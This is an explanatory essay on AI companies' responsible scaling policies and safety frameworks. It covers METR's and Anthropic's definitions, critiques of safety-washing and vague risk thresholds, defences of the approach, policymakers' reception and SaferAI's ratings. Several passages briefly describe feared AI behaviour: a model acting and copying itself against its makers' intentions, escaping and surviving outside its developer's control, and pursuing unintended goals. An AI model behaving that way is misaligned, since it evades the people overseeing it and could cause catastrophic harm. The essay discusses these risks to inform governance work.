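# Responsible Scaling Policies: Are They Safety-Washing and a Substitute for Regulation?

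## What is a responsible scaling policy, and what is it accused of?

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities in its models would call for stronger safeguards, and what it will do, up to and including a halt, if those safeguards are not ready in time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and still uses that title. Other companies use different titles, and the general term for these documents is "safety framework".

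"Scaling" means making AI systems more capable. Anthropic (2023) used it for any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power in training or from better algorithms. The worry is that dangerous abilities may arrive along with useful ones, and nobody knows quite when. Anthropic judged in 2023 that its model Claude 2 did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. It could not say how much further scaling would change that, but thought the next generation of models might pose such a risk. It was concerned that people could deliberately use a model to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It was also concerned that a model able to act and copy itself without human help might behave against its makers' intentions,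 since the methods for steering such systems are imperfect.

Some critics of the policies expect the same dangers and rate them higher. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, compared large language models with nuclear plants. Engineers can show that a plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe because they know how plants work and fail. Nobody understands large language models well enough to give the same assurance. The worry has become less hypothetical since 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone make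 a biological weapon.

### METR's definition

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2023 it went by the name ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center (ARC); METR announced its new name and its independence that December. The usual definition of an RSP comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which appeared a week after Anthropic's policy. An RSP specifies the level of capability that a developer "is prepared to handle safely with their current protective measures", and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until those measures improve. METR wanted a good policy to answer five questions:

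- Limits: which observations about a model would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe?
- Protections: which of the developer's present safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risk?
- Evaluation: how will the developer catch early warning signs promptly?
- Response: if a model passes a limit and the protections cannot catch up quickly, is the developer prepared to pause, and to treat the dangerous model with enough caution?
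- Accountability: how can outsiders check that the developer keeps its word, and that it does not change the policy in a rush or out of sight?

METR's example about biological weapons shows how the parts fit together. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build such a weapon today, and a language model might spread that expertise by coaching a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols. The developer therefore tests whether its model can do this. A model reaches one limit, which Campos quotes from METR's material, when it would let most people with any life-science degree do about as well at bioweapons development as people with specialised PhDs do without it.

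If a model gets that far, the developer needs two safeguards. It must prevent any user, inside or outside the company, from getting the model's help with a weapon, either by monitoring and restricting use or by training the model to refuse very reliably. It must also stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model without any of the restrictions.

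The missing safeguard determines what the developer has to stop doing. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, keeping the model off the market does not help much, so it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough. METR thought that adequate protections for abilities that could cause human extinction might be a very long way off, and that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

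METR also wrote that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It edited that passage on 26 October 2023, a month after publication, because some readers worried that people would think it meant the opposite.

### Anthropic's levels and the other frameworks

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Each level sets the security and conditions of use required for a given degree of danger.

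| Level | What the model can do | Security for the weights | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly nothing catastrophic: a chess program, or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs only, such as bioweapons information that a search engine would not turn up but that is too unreliable to use | Enough to stop opportunistic attackers | Ordinary good practice, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests |
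| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Enough that non-state attackers are unlikely to succeed and states face significant expense | Strong controls on misuse, and intensive attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour |
| ASL-4 and above | Undefined in 2023; Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |

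Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2. It admitted that the comparison with biosafety levels was imperfect, since the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, whereas the higher ASLs deal with systems that nobody has built. It also promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July.

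OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have the same basic structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the versions in force in December 2025. OpenAI had two thresholds in each area of risk. A model with "High" capability needed safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needed them while it was still under development. Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, it traced a foreseeable path from a model to severe harm and identified the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm in that way.

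Twelve companies had a framework by METR's count in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve in September 2026. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined them later, but eight of those twenty had not done so when METR drew up its list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published no framework, among them Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu AI, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July.

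METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight, and that was before Anthropic's February 2026 change. By METR's own definition, some of the twelve are hardly responsible scaling policies. The frameworks are also no longer entirely voluntary. California now requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union's code of practice requires one from each company that signs it.

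### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting an activity as safer, or a company as more careful, than its practices justify. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined for profitable gestures that companies present as care for the environment. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) repeats the standard example of a hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also saves the hotel money on laundry. A more closely related term is "ethics-washing", which refers to companies paying lip service to AI ethics.

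Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the term to AI safety researchers on the web forum LessWrong, a little over a year before the first RSP. One reader replied that it had been common among people working on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl probably spread the word rather than invented it. (*Safety Washing* (2026) gives it another sense again, for tests that make a language model look safer than it is.)

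Safety-washing doesn't require anyone to lie. A hotel manager may sincerely care about saving water, and a company's safety team may sincerely care about preventing catastrophe. The harm Vaintrob describes is that the public feels safer than it should, and a company already credited with being careful has less reason to do the expensive work of becoming careful.

A reader of *Beware safety-washing* noticed a weakness in the analogy with greenwashing. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but there is no settled view of the right approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show objectively that a company's approach is wrong. Critics can therefore make a stronger accusation of safety-washing by judging a company against its own claims.

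### The people in the argument

Almost everyone who argued about RSPs in 2023 had some stake in them. METR advised Anthropic on its policy and, because it tests models, stands to gain from rules that require tests. METR credits much of the idea to Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, who defended it in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). According to the discussion under *Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and long term benefit*, Christiano was also among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. Evan Hubinger, who wrote another defence, *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), disclosed at the start of it that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy.

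Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped METR with framing and language. He later called the general idea "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that he has since joined the company and led the work on the 2026 version of its policy. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that he was not at Anthropic when it made its original commitments.

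Campos has a different stake. By his own account, he had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international standards bodies when he wrote his critique, and his main recommendation was that companies should start from existing risk-management standards. Few of the early assessments came from people without a preferred approach, though that doesn't make any of them wrong.

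### Three charges

The critics' case contains three complaints, and a policy could be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

One accusation is that the policies gave companies undeserved legitimacy by making it look responsible to keep scaling when nobody had shown that it was. Campos objected to the name for this reason. Supporting evidence would be legislators, journalists or job applicants who took a published policy as proof that a company had its risks under control when the company could not show that it did. Evidence against the accusation would be that these audiences mostly read the policies as a warning, or that the companies' practice matched their claims. The Future of Life Institute reported that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public in terms that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or stance on legislation. That is a bad sign, but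 it isn't quite enough to support the accusation, because the reassurance may not have come from the safety frameworks.

Another complaint is that a company which writes, interprets and amends its own limits is not bound by them. Campos pointed to thresholds with no probabilities attached, and to a clause METR suggested that might let a company continue if its rivals were reckless enough. The complaint would be well supported if a model clearly reached a limit and the company reinterpreted, rewrote or waived the limit and kept going. It would be weakened if a company held back a product, at real cost to its business, because its policy required it, or if independent reviewers given the same text and test results agreed on whether the company had complied. A revision alone is not evidence for either side, since Anthropic said from the start that it would revise its policy as it learned more.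 It matters more whether the revisions tightened or loosened the limits, and whether they came just as the old wording began to constrain the company.

The most consequential charge is that these voluntary policies made binding rules less likely, later or weaker. Campos expected companies to push for a weak version of the policies and lawmakers to accept it, because lawmakers would struggle to tell weak from strong when neither version quantified the risk. One commenter objected that this was the real crux and that Campos had given it only a throwaway paragraph. Christiano, a leading defender of RSPs, wrote that he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made regulation harder.

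Evidence that RSPs forestalled regulation would include lawmakers citing them as a reason to drop or soften a bill, and companies urging lawmakers to do so. Evidence against this would include laws that came sooner, or demanded more, because lawmakers had working policies to copy. But nobody can observe what legislatures would have done without RSPs, and the same fact can support either side. For example, California made a voluntary practice a legal duty, which looks like success for a pilot scheme, but it left each developer to describe its own thresholds, which looks more like an industry setting its own limits.

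Answering one of these charges can strengthen another. A precise policy that a company visibly obeyed would answer the complaint about limits, but it might also persuade legislators that they didn't need to act.

Defenders answer that an imperfect first draft is much better than nothing, because it makes a company state its limits publicly and prepare safeguards before any law requires it to. They also expect these policies to make good regulation easier, since lawmakers can build on procedures companies have already tried.

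## Did the word "responsible" make continued scaling look safer than it was?

In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos objected to the name itself. He argued that a company with a "responsible scaling policy" has announced that it will scale before running the tests that are supposed to decide whether it should, which rules out one obvious way of reducing the risk, to stop scaling. Joe Collman made a similar point in the LessWrong discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*. People who read the title "responsible fishing policy" expect fishing to continue under some restrictions. Collman preferred "responsible training and deployment policy".

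Campos also objected to how METR and Anthropic described the danger. A diagram in METR's post showed a "safe region" in which protective measures stay ahead of dangerous capabilities, but METR gave no argument that the future would look like that. Campos and others in the field expected language models to reach a level of risk that nobody could manage in the foreseeable future. Anthropic had already listed the protections it would consider sufficient for ASL-3 models, which might have basic bioweapons abilities, while it was still working out how to measure the biological risk. Campos wondered whether any result of that work could make the company stop for two years.

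Campos was also unhappy that Anthropic had called the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers did not intend) "speculative" and had spent about three lines on why it was unlikely in the next generation of models. A risk can be speculative because it is far-fetched or because nobody has studied it enough, and a casual reader will probably assume the first. In the safety engineering that Campos took as his model, not knowing enough about a risk is no reason to consider it low.

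Campos's harshest suggestion was that "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name if a company could not rule out a 1% risk of extinction. He had asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 model was to cause human extinction in a given year, assuming that companies measured capabilities no better than they did in 2023. Some estimates were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. A constant annual risk of 1% would come to about 10% over a decade, and one of 5% to about 40%. These were guesses from an informal poll, and Campos wanted an independent panel to produce better ones. But his argument for the name requires only that the company can't show the risk is below 1%.

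Campos proposed calling responsible scaling policies "voluntary safety commitments". Each company would open its document with a disclaimer that it had made the commitments on its own, in the middle of a race, and thought they helped. It would add that it could not show they were enough to manage catastrophic risks, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. The company would also point to a second document listing the measures it thought would be enough, and ask governments to require them. It could promise to follow those measures itself if every other large developer did so under reliable enforcement.

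### Temporary pauses

Hubinger had argued that RSPs were a better way to get a pause than campaigning for one, because a company could write down when it must stop and what it must do before it resumes. Anthony Aguirre disagreed in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*. Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He objected to presuming that a pause would end "once" the company had the right protections. There might be no known way to make the next generation of systems safe, and it might not even be possible. A company that decides for itself when to resume also faces the competitive pressure that made it reluctant to pause.

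Aguirre suggested the names "controlled scaling" or "safety-first scaling", though both keep the word "scaling", which Collman wanted to remove. On 30 October 2023, his Future of Life Institute published a rival scheme in its *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)*. It kept Anthropic's idea of AI Safety Levels but would make the requirements legally binding. Developers would have to demonstrate to government-appointed experts that they met the standards, and any system that fell short would have to stop immediately.

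In principle, an RSP could also lead to a very long pause. METR had allowed for an indefinite one, and Hubinger pointed out that people who wanted a full stop could get it through an RSP with conditions no company could meet. But he didn't think companies or governments would accept a full stop yet.

A remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made critics doubt that the company had such a pause in mind. In an October 2023 podcast interview, he said that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Adam Scholl, who had proposed the word "safety-washing" to AI safety researchers the year before, quoted this under Hubinger's post and took it to mean that Amodei liked RSPs partly because they constrained scaling so little. The remark can be read more innocently, since Amodei went on to say that the plan slows a company when a specific type of model poses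 a critical danger. Most people would want a safety rule to work like that, but such a rule only works if the company's tests find the danger. In the same interview, Amodei described pausing as an extreme position that didn't make much sense to him, although he had some sympathy with the fear behind it.

### The motte-and-bailey charge

Another commenter under Hubinger's post accused supporters of RSPs of a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting an ambitious claim and, when challenged, falling back on a different one that is easier to defend. According to the commenter, supporters praised an ideal policy, and the credit went to the much weaker policies that companies had written.

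The commenter suggested that in an ideal policy, a company might promise to run, say, five specific tests for ten specific dangerous capabilities, to stop scaling if a model scored above a set number, and to use specific safeguards that it had reason to think would work. Anthropic's policy seemed far vaguer, especially about ASL-4, where the company planned to work out the details later. The commenter feared that policymakers would get too favourable an impression, but wasn't convinced that anyone intended this. The commenter wanted companies and METR to tell governments that a moratorium or a licensing regime would be great, and that RSPs might be useful in the meantime.

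Hubinger replied that he was deliberately describing how things could go well, had also mentioned ways they could fail, and did not think RSPs were enough on their own. Another reader thought the comparison was unfair because nobody knew how to write the ideal policy. The commenter agreed, and saw that as a reason to stop promoting RSPs to governments.

Hubinger answered Campos more bluntly. He agreed that the current RSPs were insufficient and doubted that this was what anyone disagreed about. That is a good reply to the accusation that supporters had claimed the first policies were enough, but a weaker one to a complaint about what a minister or a journalist would infer from the name and the publicity. They would not have read a comment thread where experts agreed that the policies fell short.

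Hubinger did oversell how well companies can test what a model is capable of. He wrote that, with fine-tuning and careful engineering, they could do this "reliably and robustly". David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, at unpredictable times, and that a model with tools or inside a larger system may do far more than tests of the model alone suggest. Hubinger conceded that his statement was probably too strong, though he thought companies could handle the problem, for instance by keeping their largest models mostly in-house. An RSP depends on these tests, so a policymaker who believed his original statement would have been too confident in RSPs.

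### Christiano's concession

Christiano conceded the most to critics of the name. He thought that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. But he also thought it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction are not being "responsible". A tenfold cut would leave a 1% risk if the risk started at 10%, so even a policy that worked this well could leave companies open to that complaint.

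He added that a more pessimistic person might expect a risk above 10% even if every developer had a very good RSP. That person can't also believe that RSPs would cut the risk tenfold, unless they think a catastrophe is almost certain without them. A fall from 30% to 10%, for example, is only a threefold cut.

All these figures are guesses. The tenfold cut applied to the kind of policy Christiano had been advocating. He called Anthropic's policy a significant step in the right direction, with a long way to go. Anyone who used the tenfold figure to defend a policy already in force would be committing the motte-and-bailey.

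Christiano saw some merit in the word, because a company that calls itself responsible has made a claim that others can attack if it can't defend it. But he thought it would be bad if the word gave people a false sense of security, and he concluded that "responsible scaling policy" may not be the right name. He cared more that developers lay out which protections each dangerous capability requires, how they will measure those capabilities, and what they will do if the protections are not ready. He and Campos were fairly close on the name, and disagreed more about whether to build on these policies or start from existing risk-management standards.

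### METR's edit

METR kept the name, but its edit of 26 October 2023 changed more than the passage on regulation. A forum copy, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, still has the earlier wording.

| Subject | Original wording | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of RSPs | "One of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes | High-quality RSPs, widely adopted, would significantly reduce risk compared with "business as usual", but voluntary commitments will not be enough |
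| People who want a moratorium | RSPs are a "pragmatic middle ground" between them and people who think it is too early to worry | RSPs have "broad appeal" and should attract both groups |
| What an RSP should signal | That the developer "will in fact" notice when scaling is too dangerous, and react appropriately | "Ideally", how likely the developer is to do so |
| Regulation | No disclaimer in the introduction | RSPs are a first step for companies, and METR does not intend them as a substitute for regulation |

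METR explained in a footnote that, besides worrying about regulation, readers feared people would see conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. METR's staff held varying views on that.

These changes were substantial. The original "will in fact" encouraged outsiders to treat a published RSP as good evidence that a company would stop in time, and METR weakened it within a month, so the critics had a point about the early language. But METR kept some of that language. It still looked forward to a time when several developers would have "strong, practical, field-tested RSPs", a phrase that one reader of the original had called tailor-made for a false sense of security. It also kept the diagram, as a "rough illustration" of what RSPs aim to do. METR's new disclaimer did not go as far as the one Campos wanted, because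 METR still hoped that regulators would learn from RSPs.

### What policymakers made of the phrase

Anthropic had said it hoped its policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers", and politicians quickly adopted the phrase "responsible scaling". By the time of its edit, METR could cite a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary.

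Donelan had asked leading AI companies in September to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The request covered nine areas, and the first was "responsible capability scaling". In the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), officials broke this down into seven practices, including assessing risks before developing a model, setting limits on acceptable risk in advance, and preparing to pause development or deployment if a model reached a limit without the agreed protections. So the government's version of responsible scaling still included the possibility of a pause. Officials also warned against treating the document as mandatory government policy, and said that some of the measures might prove infeasible or undesirable.

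The UK government was less careful in its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, which described responsible capability scaling as "something several are already putting into action". Two weeks earlier, Hubinger had written that only Anthropic had published an RSP, and OpenAI told the summit that it was still designing its framework. Officials may have been counting companies that followed some of the seven practices, but readers would have thought the approach was further along than it was. The government also wrote that developers would pause "until better safety mechanisms are in place", the presumption Aguirre had objected to. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, was more cautious and called the companies' transparency a first step towards assurance.

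The best evidence of what policymakers concluded is the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarizes the first day's discussions. Donelan chaired a session on what developers should do to "scale capability responsibly". Despite that title, participants were still debating how far to scale and whether scaling was inevitable. Her summary also called company policies "just the baseline" and said governments would still have to write their own standards and rules. In a session on losing control of AI, chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo, participants considered tighter restrictions on some frontier development and "potentially even a pause".

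People who thought RSPs had the problem under control probably wouldn't write this. But these are short public summaries of meetings that included companies and academics as well as ministers, and few governments would announce in one that they were happy to leave safety to the companies.

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei also described RSPs as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, and called Anthropic's policy "almost certainly imperfect in a bunch of ways". Anthropic's *Policy Recap Q4 2023* repeated that the policy was not an alternative to regulation. A commenter on the speech welcomed this but wanted Amodei to acknowledge that proving a system safe might be extremely difficult, and to support international coordination that could end the race. Campos wanted companies to tell governments not to adopt their policies, whereas Amodei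 invited governments to turn the best elements into testing and auditing regimes.

There is less evidence from the United States. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, mentioned the policy in a submission to the Senate, *Jared Kaplan Statement*, but that shows only that senators could have read about it.

Evidence of what policymakers believed is missing. No minister or legislator seems to have described an RSP as proof that a company was safe, and no survey seems to have asked officials about this. There is also no good record of what companies and METR told governments in private. The UK government did publish a survey of the public in nine countries alongside the companies' policies. When asked whom they would trust with overall responsibility for making AI safe, people in seven of the countries most often chose an AI safety institute. That shows a preference for outside oversight,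 but not how anyone understood an RSP. Campos's prediction that the name would mislead policymakers is therefore plausible but unproven, and the clearest public statement from Bletchley is evidence against it.

### The move to neutral names

The phrase became less common outside Anthropic. OpenAI explained that it preferred "Preparedness Framework" because a model's capabilities can increase dramatically without much more scale, for example through better algorithms, though METR and Anthropic had both defined "scaling" broadly enough to include these. OpenAI's objection was about accuracy, not false reassurance. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi welcomed the choice and recalled that he and many others had objected to Anthropic's name as inaccurate.

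At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish "safety frameworks", and the UK's AI Safety Institute used a similar term for its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. METR itself switched to "frontier safety policies". The critics may have influenced these changes, but the only reason on record is OpenAI's. In its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI still credited METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies as an influence, and Anthropic has kept the name.

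A policy with a neutral title can still be oversold. METR came to define frontier safety policies as protocols for ensuring that risks "are kept at an acceptable level", which is at least as reassuring as "responsible". A company can hardly show that it has kept risks at an acceptable level unless it first states what level it considers acceptable.

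## Are the thresholds too vague to hold a company to?

Regulators in several dangerous industries state the acceptable level of risk as a number. In UK nuclear power, a plant is unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and "broadly acceptable" if the risk is below 1 in a million. In US aviation, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared these industries with AI companies, which did not seem to have set any such limits.

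Campos had made the same complaint in 2023. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, he described six steps that most dangerous industries follow, with minor variations:

1. Set a tolerance. The company decides how likely and how severe a harm it is willing to risk. One of Campos's illustrations was a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.
2. Identify the risks. It searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, including things nobody is worried about yet.
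3. Assess them. It estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk and compares them with the tolerance.
4. Treat them. It changes the project until every risk is within the tolerance, for example by taking away a model's internet access.
5. Monitor them. It checks that the risks stay where it expected and that it hasn't missed a major one.
6. Report. It tells the people exposed to the risk how large it is and what the company is doing about it.

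Campos thought tests for dangerous capabilities were valuable but belonged in the fifth step. He argued that RSPs used them in place of the third step and mostly skipped the first two. He considered the second step important because the worst accidents tend to surprise the people in charge. He noted that the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought the accident they caused was possible.

### METR's components and ISO 31000

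To show what METR's five components lacked, Campos compared them with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guidelines on risk management.

| METR's component | Closest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing from METR's version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Risk criteria: how much risk, and of what type, the organisation will take | A stated likelihood of harm, and so any argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
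| Protections and evaluation | Risk analysis and evaluation: study the sources, likelihood and consequences of each risk, then compare the result with the criteria | A systematic search for risks, including those that arise when several capabilities combine |
| Response | Risk treatment: avoid, reduce, share or knowingly keep the risk, under a plan that names who is responsible | A level of risk that the safeguards have to achieve |
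| Accountability | Monitoring, review and reporting | Not much, though ISO encourages organisations to report to the people a risk affects |

The third row matters most for Anthropic's ASL-3. Campos wrote that the ASL-3 security measures left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal the model, and that he knew of no supporter of RSPs who denied this. That might be acceptable if those countries kept the weights secure and did little damage with them. But Anthropic had not said how much risk was too much, so nobody could tell whether the measures were good enough.

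The comparison is less damning than it looks, because ISO 31000 is not very demanding. Campos admitted that most people working on European standards considered it weak, and that risk managers in fields such as medical devices considered it extremely weak. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should take account of its obligations and its stakeholders' views, but it can choose its own criteria. It can even take more of a risk to pursue an opportunity. A company could therefore follow ISO 31000 and accept a 5% chance of catastrophe. But if the company published its criteria, everybody else could at least see the 5% and object.

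### Why "the majority"?

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, and a risk threshold sets the acceptable amount and likelihood of harm. In Koessler and colleagues' template for a risk threshold, a model may add no more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

METR set its capability threshold for biological weapons at the point where a model brings the majority of life-science graduates up to specialist level. Campos asked why it had to be the majority, and whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of them. His own answer was "Maybe, maybe not", because METR had not connected the threshold to a level of risk.

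Suppose, hypothetically, that the world has ten million life-science graduates. A model that gave 10% of them the skills of a specialist would not reach METR's limit, but a million more people would have those skills. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of them would want to make a weapon, how many could get the materials, how often they would succeed and how many people would die. METR made an implicit judgement about all of this when it chose the word "majority", but did not spell it out.

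In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger argued that most dangerous capabilities are probably highly correlated, so a company could measure almost any of them and get fair warning about the rest. If he is right, the exact wording of a threshold is less important. A model that helps 10% of graduates this year may well help most of them next year, and it doesn't matter much which test catches it. But the correlation doesn't show where a company should draw the line, and a year's delay is serious if a million people already have the skills.

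A risk threshold can be just as vague as a capability threshold. Google promised in 2018 that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues counted this as a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one".

### What "unlikely" could mean

Anthropic's first policy said that an ASL-3 model would not itself pose a threat of escaping and copying itself, because it was "unlikely" to be able to survive in the outside world and "unlikely" to get past even simple security. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000, and he found the other two figures alarming.

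Anthropic didn't say what period the figure covers. If it is a yearly chance *p* that stays the same, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Yearly chance | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 65% |
| 1 in 100 | About 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1% |

So the same word covers a disaster that will probably happen within a decade and one that probably won't happen within a century. But Anthropic's sentence described two unlikely things, and a model would have to manage both. If each had an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of both would be 1 in 100. They are probably not independent, though, since a model clever enough to break out is more likely to be able to survive.

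Campos also argued that vague words make it impossible to hold a company responsible afterwards. If a company calls an accident unlikely and it happens anyway, no one can tell whether the company managed the risk badly or had very bad luck. If the company had instead put the odds at 1 in 1,000, the accident would be strong evidence of bad management.

### A chained estimate

The independent panel that Campos wanted would estimate the risk from an ASL-3 model by breaking it into parts. How likely is it that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran will steal the model in a given year? If one of them does, how likely is the model to leak, and how likely is someone to use it for biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks? All the numbers in this example are invented:

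| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| A state steals the weights in a given year | 5% |
| The weights leak, if a state has stolen them | 20% |
| Someone uses the leaked model in a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people, if the weights have leaked | 2% |
| All three (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.02) | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 a year |

The panel would make similar estimates for other routes to disaster, such as a paying customer who gets around the safeguards, and add them up. The company could then compare the total with its tolerance. If it tolerated a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from theft and leaks, it would have to halve the risk in the table, for example by halving the chance of theft. The security team would then know how much it has to improve. Some of the steps can also be checked against experience, because thefts and leaks happen more often than catastrophes.

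Errors multiply too. The true risk is about 1 in 185 a year if each of the three guesses is three times too low, and about 1 in 135,000 if each is three times too high. These risks differ by a factor of more than 700, even though an error of only a factor of three would be quite good for guesses like these.

It is also uncertain how much risk to tolerate. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, checked Anthropic's policy against the UK government's guidance on responsible capability scaling. Its main recommendation, in *Responsible Scaling*, is that companies define verifiable risk thresholds based on what other industries tolerate. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, IAPS found maximum tolerances ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year, and "broadly acceptable" levels about a hundred times lower. The invented estimate of 1 in 5,000 would exceed even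 the highest of these limits.

IAPS tentatively suggested that Anthropic put its ASL-4 threshold in the maximum range and its ASL-3 threshold in the broadly acceptable range, and thought the existing thresholds probably exceeded both. It also wanted companies to state in absolute terms how much risk a model adds. Doubling a risk adds very little if the risk was 1 in a billion, but a great deal if it was 1 in 100. Ultimately, IAPS wanted a government or industry body to standardise these thresholds. Otherwise, a company could pick a convenient number from a range that spans a factor of a million.

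### SaferAI's ratings

Campos's organisation, SaferAI, began rating companies in October 2024. It looked at how each company searched its models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risks, and gave a score out of 5. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that Anthropic scored highest of the six companies with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral "very weak". xAI got zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management. Campos told Chow that the ratings were meant to fill a gap until governments made their own assessments.

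SaferAI published a second round of ratings in July 2025, and this time no company did better than "weak", TIME reported. In December, SaferAI's researchers published a fuller assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Five companies appear in all three assessments.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
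| Anthropic | 44% (2.2 out of 5) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

The first two columns don't show simply who improved, because the 2024 ratings took account of everything a company had published, including research and reports on individual models, whereas the later ones covered only the safety framework. This probably hurt Google DeepMind, which Campos said did good safety research but made few solid commitments. Its spokesperson complained that the 2025 assessments did not cover all of the company's safety work. Anthropic's score fell partly because it had narrowed its security commitments days before releasing its Claude 4 models. The gains by Meta and xAI are easier to interpret, since both had written down much more than before. Campos told Semafor that putting plans in writing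 at all had been "a big step" for many companies.

### The December 2025 study

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

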